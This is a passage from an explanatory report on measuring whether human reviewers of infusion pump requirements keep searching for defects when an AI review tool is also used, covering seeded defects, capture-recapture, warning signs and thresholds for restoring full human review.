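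When reviewers work without AI, the company can also measure their recall without planting defects. It runs the tool separately and checks how many of the tool's confirmed defects the reviewer also found. If the tool has 30 confirmed defects and the nurse found nine of them, the nurse's recall for that kind of defect is about 30%. A fall to 10% the following year would be a reason for concern, but this measure does not cover missing conditions that the tool cannot find.

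### Warning signs in the review data

The easiest change to ordinary reviews is to add a form field that records who found each defect and whether they had already seen the tool's report. The company can then count the defects that only people found. If this number falls, either the tool has improved or people have stopped searching. Planted defects that the tool misses help to show which has happened, because reviewers who still search will keep finding them.

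Other warning signs are that nobody comments on requirements the tool did not flag, or that comments cluster around its reports, as they did among the developers in Tufano's study. Reviewers' lists may also become more alike. Reviewers who accept nearly every report within seconds are probably not checking them. Perhaps the most telling sign is that reviewers stop asking questions whose answers are not in the document, such as whether staff on the ward keep the doors shut. All of these signs can have innocent explanations, so they justify running a seeded test but do not prove that people have stopped searching.

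### Tracing later failures back to the review

When a defect turns up in testing, in a trial on a ward or after an incident, the company should check what happened to it in the review. If the tool missed the closed door and the nurse spent 20 minutes on the alarm section but commented only on the tool's reports, the likely cause is an omission error. If the nurse raised the problem but somebody deleted it while merging the lists, the fault lies in the merge rather than the search. The company can tell these cases apart only if it has kept the reviewers' original lists, the tool's report and the version of the model that produced it.

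Defects that testers and ward staff find before the pump goes on sale are especially useful evidence because they are more common than serious incidents and appear sooner.

### When to restore the full search

The company should decide in advance what result would make it restore a full human search, because bad results are easy to explain away. El Emam and Laitenberger cite a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which more than half of respondents had never reinspected anything. At AT&T, teams skipped second inspections even when their own data indicated a need for them.

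Suppose earlier tests without the tool showed that reviewers find 70% of the seeds the tool misses. The company could restore the full search whenever they find 10 or fewer of 20 such seeds. Reviewers whose recall is still 70% would score that low by chance about 5% of the time, and reviewers whose recall had dropped to 40% would do so about 87% of the time. An unnecessary full search takes a few days of work, so a pump maker should accept some false alarms rather than wait for statistical certainty.

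| Method | Main cost | How people can game it | Result that should restore full human search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded defects | A keeper's time, and reviewers' time spent on planted defects | Managers plant easy defects, or reviewers warn each other | Recall for seeds the tool misses falls to the agreed level |
| Capture-recapture | At least two full, separate readings | Reviewers compare notes, which increases the overlap | The estimated share of defects found, leaving out the tool's findings, is below the agreed threshold |
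| Reviews without AI | A full reading of some sections | Reviewers secretly use another AI tool | Readers without the report find clearly more of the serious defects that the tool misses |
| Defects only people found | One more field on the form | Reviewers claim the tool's findings as their own, or log trivial defects | The number falls and recall for seeded defects falls too |
| Tracing later failures | Keeping records and investigating each case | Investigators blame something else or call the defect unforeseeable | A serious defect got through in a section that nobody had searched |

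Reviewers are more likely to game a test when their scores bring rewards or penalties. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on fake threats, which gives screeners a reason to look for signs of a fake instead of signs of a bomb. Similarly, if a pump maker ties the nurse's pay to finding seeded defects, the nurse could learn to spot those instead of real ones.

A bad result also casts doubt on earlier reviews. If reviewers passed the seeded test in January and failed it in July, the company can't tell when they stopped searching, so somebody has to reread every safety-critical section they approved in between.
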